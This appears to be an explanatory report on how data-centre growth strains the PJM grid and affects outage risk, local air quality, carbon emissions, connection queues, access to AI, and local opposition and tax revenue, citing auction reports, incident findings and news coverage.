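PJM aims for enough spare capacity that supply falls short on only one day in ten years, on average. For the year from June 2028, that requires installed capacity 20% above forecast peak demand. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) implies a peak of about 166 GW, so the target is about 199 GW. PJM has about 190 GW, a margin of 14.7%.

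The shortfall in installed capacity is therefore about 8.7 GW. The better-known figure of 6,831 MW is the same gap after PJM discounts each plant's capacity for the risk that it won't be available when the grid needs it most.

| Delivery year | Target margin | Margin PJM obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
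| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

PJM had a comfortable surplus of generating capacity until recently. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), owners closed about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023. New gas plants replaced many of the old coal ones, and demand was flat, so the lost surplus wasn't needed until data centres raised demand. Since 2020, developers have also cancelled about 24 GW of power projects that already had signed grid agreements.

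### What the shortfall means for outages

mestes, in *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS*, calls the remaining margin healthy and points out that it is close to PJM's target in many earlier auctions. That is true, but the target has risen for a reason. PJM's models now put more of the risk in winter. Demand on winter mornings is growing faster than summer demand, and solar panels produce little at dawn. A margin that was enough in 2021 may not be enough in 2028.

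mestes also argues that there is only a 10% chance that once-in-ten-years conditions will occur in the year when PJM is short. But 10% is roughly the yearly risk with a full 20% margin. With less in reserve, milder conditions are enough to cause a shortage.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much the risk could rise:

1. Suppose that demand and breakdowns in the worst hour of the year follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 GW.
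2. To keep the chance of a shortage at 10%, PJM needs a cushion of 1.28 standard deviations, or 12.8 GW, above the average outcome.
3. Taking away 6.8 GW leaves a cushion of 6 GW, or 0.6 standard deviations.
4. The chance that the worst hour exceeds that cushion is about 27%.

With a standard deviation of 15 GW, the answer is 20%. Both standard deviations are assumptions, so this is not a forecast, but it suggests that a shortfall of this size could double or nearly triple the risk. The most likely result of such a shortage would be rotating outages, in which utilities cut off one group of customers at a time, usually for about an hour each.

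The shortfall may shrink. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year and relied on utilities' forecasts of data-centre demand. According to R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, PJM has already cut its summer forecast for 2027/28 by 4,400 MW, two thirds of that year's shortfall, after it began to leave out projects that showed no activity or financial commitment. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM's planned one-time purchase of extra capacity could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts again.

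Most of the danger disappears if those lower forecasts are right, but if they are too low, the purchase would come too late to help in 2028. The new plants don't have to be running until the 2032/33 delivery year, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*.

Electricity supply in PJM's region was already tight several times in 2026. In May PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW in reserve during a heatwave, and the Department of Energy authorised it to call on data centres' backup generators as a last resort. Preliminary data suggest that demand set an all-time record on 2 July, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of PJM's region. That evening PJM warned large customers in parts of Maryland and Virginia that they might have to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, but it never gave the order. In October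 the Department of Energy issued another emergency order, which covered four days.

### Who would lose power first

Under current rules, PJM can't order utilities to cut off data centres before homes. It can call on customers who have agreed to reduce their use in return for payment, and sometimes on backup generators under a federal order. If that isn't enough, it tells utilities how much demand to cut, and the utilities choose which customers to disconnect under state rules.

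PJM tried to change this in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes the proposal, which covered new sites of 50 MW or more that hadn't arranged their own supply by June 2027. These sites would have had to cut their power use before customers in paid programmes did, and would have been paid half the rate that PJM uses for penalties in those programmes. The treatment of existing data centres would not have changed.

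FERC's rejection of the plan in October was mainly about who has the authority to set the rules, since at least one of its members, David Rosner, agrees with the aim. He said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators must write the rules, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

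Texas has gone further with a 2025 law that requires new customers of 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Elsewhere, households could well lose power while a nearby data centre keeps running, because utilities usually rotate outages among neighbourhood circuits and a large data centre often has its own connection to the high-voltage grid.

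Cutting off data centres would usually do less harm than cutting off homes, because most data centres, unlike most homes, have backup generators. But these generators mostly burn diesel, so they would pollute the air nearby for a few hours.

### When data centres disconnect all at once

Equipment in a data centre monitors the supply voltage. If the voltage moves outside a set range, the site switches to batteries and then to its own generators. This protects the computers, but when dozens of sites have similar settings, one small fault can cause them all to disconnect from the grid at the same time.

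The largest such event in PJM's history took place in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and preliminary findings from the utility Dominion give the sequence:

1. A wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. This caused a short circuit.
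2. Protective equipment disconnected the line within two to three cycles of the alternating current, about a twentieth of a second. It then tried several times to reconnect the line, as designed, and the fault recurred each time.
3. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to their own supply.
4. With so much demand gone, the voltage on the grid rose. The high voltage made more data centres, using another 1,099 MW, switch over too.
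5. PJM told power plants to reduce their output and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Operators also switched on equipment that lowers the voltage.
6. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

The two waves add up to slightly more than PJM's total of roughly 3,800 MW, and both sets of figures are preliminary. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22%. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

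The grid coped easily this time, but these events are getting bigger. Two earlier ones, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1.5 GW each. The latest one, in July, disconnected roughly 60% of the 6.4 GW combined maximum demand of Northern Virginia's two main clusters of data centres. CSIS expects the area to reach at least 20 GW by 2030, and the same share of 20 GW would be about 12 GW. A surge in voltage or frequency after a loss that large could damage equipment or make power plants disconnect, which could leave the grid short of power moments later.

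Henry writes in *Large Load Risk* that NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, has reviewed similar events in both Virginia and Texas.

"These data centers are too sensitive," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. They disconnect from the grid during minor disturbances, a fault engineers know how to fix because wind and solar farms once had it too. Manufacturers had set the farms' electronics to disconnect, and in 2019 PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for keeping them connected.

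Binding rules are coming slowly. Six days before the July event, the federal regulator ordered NERC to submit its first standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026. Those standards will cover connection requirements and the data that operators need to model such sites. A standard for the minimum disturbance that a data centre must ride through will probably follow in 2027. PJM filed its own ride-through rules in November, according to The Vanguard USA.

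### Nitrogen dioxide in Memphis

Burning gas at high temperature makes nitrogen in the air combine with oxygen. The products include nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and helps form ozone. Large power plants usually have tall chimneys and equipment that removes most of the nitrogen dioxide. Small rented turbines may have neither, and they often stand much closer to homes.

The best-known dispute is over the turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry around it. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite measurements from before and after the site opened. Peak nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, according to the results, which *Time* published in August 2025.

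Those percentages don't measure how much more pollution people breathed. A satellite measures nitrogen dioxide in the whole column of air below it, and the peak depends on a few days' weather. Comparing two periods also can't separate the turbines' emissions from those of other industry nearby.

The city of Memphis had the air sampled at three places in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents of the turbines, objected that the tests left out ozone. A few days of sampling is also weak evidence of air quality over a whole year. Neither set of measurements establishes how much the turbines harmed residents' health, which would require long-term monitoring on the ground, upwind and downwind of the site.

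The legal dispute was over whether xAI needed an air permit for turbines it had run for about a year without one. Local officials said that temporary equipment didn't need a permit. Opponents argued that federal law had no such exemption for a plant of that size. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW.

### Carbon emissions

Data centres cause a small but growing share of global emissions. In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the IEA estimated that generating electricity for them emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. It projected about 300 million tonnes by 2035 in its main scenario and 500 million if AI grows much faster. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use in these projections because the IEA expects grids to get cleaner.

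These figures use each grid's average emissions, which can understate what new data centres add. Wind, solar and nuclear plants already run whenever they can, so when a data centre increases demand, a gas or coal plant usually produces more.

Emissions from on-site gas plants are easier to attribute to data centres. The plants that the IEA expects by 2030 could meet a constant demand of roughly 9 to 21 GW, or 79 to 184 TWh a year. At half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for smaller gas generators, they would emit about 40 to 90 million tonnes a year. That is up to half of what the IEA estimated all data centres emitted in 2025.

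Delayed coal closures have a similar effect. Suppose a 1 GW coal plant runs at half its capacity for one more year instead of being replaced by a modern gas plant. It generates 4.4 TWh and emits about 1 tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.4 for gas, so the delay adds about 2.6 million tonnes.

Data centres are only one reason for these delays, and coal is still declining in PJM's region. The coal capacity PJM bought fell by 2,941 MW in the July 2026 auction, mostly because plants closed or switched to gas, according to PJM.

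### Who waits while data centres connect

Where utilities allocate grid capacity on a first come, first served basis, a data centre that applies early can reserve all the spare capacity in an area, leaving later applicants to wait for new lines.

West London is the clearest example of electricity shortages threatening new housing. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned developers in Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow that some housing projects might not get enough electricity until 2035. Data centres had been built in the area to be near major fibre-optic cables, and they had taken much of the remaining capacity. Network companies later found ways to connect many of the smaller projects sooner.

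In 2023, when Ukraine urgently needed shells, the ammunition maker Nammo said it couldn't expand its largest plant, in Norway, because a new data centre for TikTok was using the region's spare electricity. The local network company confirmed that it had promised the capacity to the data centre first.

Neither case was about AI, and both began before the present boom. They show that the conflict happens, but not how often. There is even less evidence from the United States, where the best-documented waits are those of data centres and power plants themselves. When a factory is built elsewhere, it is hard to prove that electricity was the reason.

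### Who might lose access to AI

Doubling the price of electricity raises the yearly cost of a data centre by only about 7%, so expensive electricity alone would hardly make AI unaffordable. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 suggests that a shortage of working data centres matters more.

An AI company without enough computing power has to decide whom to serve. It earns most from businesses that pay for heavy use, so it would probably start by giving free users lower limits and weaker models. University researchers, small companies and people in poorer countries would also have trouble matching what large firms pay. These predictions are inferred from prices, and there is hardly any direct evidence so far of who has lost access. However, the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, so today's level of service should keep getting cheaper even if access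 to the newest models becomes less equal.

### Local opposition

A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. Residents' usual complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland.

Opponents have won a number of cases:

- In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue.
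- The same month, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year.
- Also in August 2025, a judge in Virginia cancelled the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for more than 30 data centres in Prince William County, because officials hadn't given proper notice of a public hearing.

But a local refusal often isn't final. The developer of Project Blue continued with a revised plan outside Tucson's city limits. In September 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead. A small local government may be unable to afford a long lawsuit against a developer with billions of dollars at stake.

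Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents helped to block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that they helped to delay. The blocked projects equal less than 5% of the more than $400 billion that the largest technology companies invested in 2025. This comparison is rough, because developers would have spent the $18 billion over several years and some of the projects might have failed anyway.

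### Jobs and tax revenue

The main local benefit of a data centre is tax revenue. Virginia's legislative auditor found in 2024 that data centres provided up to 31% of local government revenue in the five counties and cities with the most established markets, but less than 1% in others. Data centres contain expensive equipment that local governments can tax, and they need few schools or roads.

Data centres provide far fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs. According to the auditor, building a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at its peak, while running it takes about 50. The auditor credited the industry with 74,000 jobs across Virginia, including jobs at suppliers. Most came from construction, so many depend on companies continuing to build.

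States often give up some tax revenue to attract data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The county that hosts a data centre keeps the property tax, while electricity customers elsewhere share the grid costs.

### Whether consent is becoming a limit

Public opposition already blocks data centres in some places. It has less effect on how many are built overall, because a developer who is refused in one town can usually try another. That effect would be much larger if whole states, or most places with spare power, refused.

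Opposition also slows the supply of electricity. According to Columbia University research cited by PJM, at least 30% of large wind and solar projects are cancelled while developers are seeking a site and permits, largely because of local rules and opposition. PJM has about 57 GW of power projects that have finished their grid studies and have a connection agreement or an offer of one, but many are stuck for reasons such as local permits. A community that blocks a solar farm or a transmission line can therefore delay data centres hundreds of kilometres away and worsen the shortage for everyone on the same grid.
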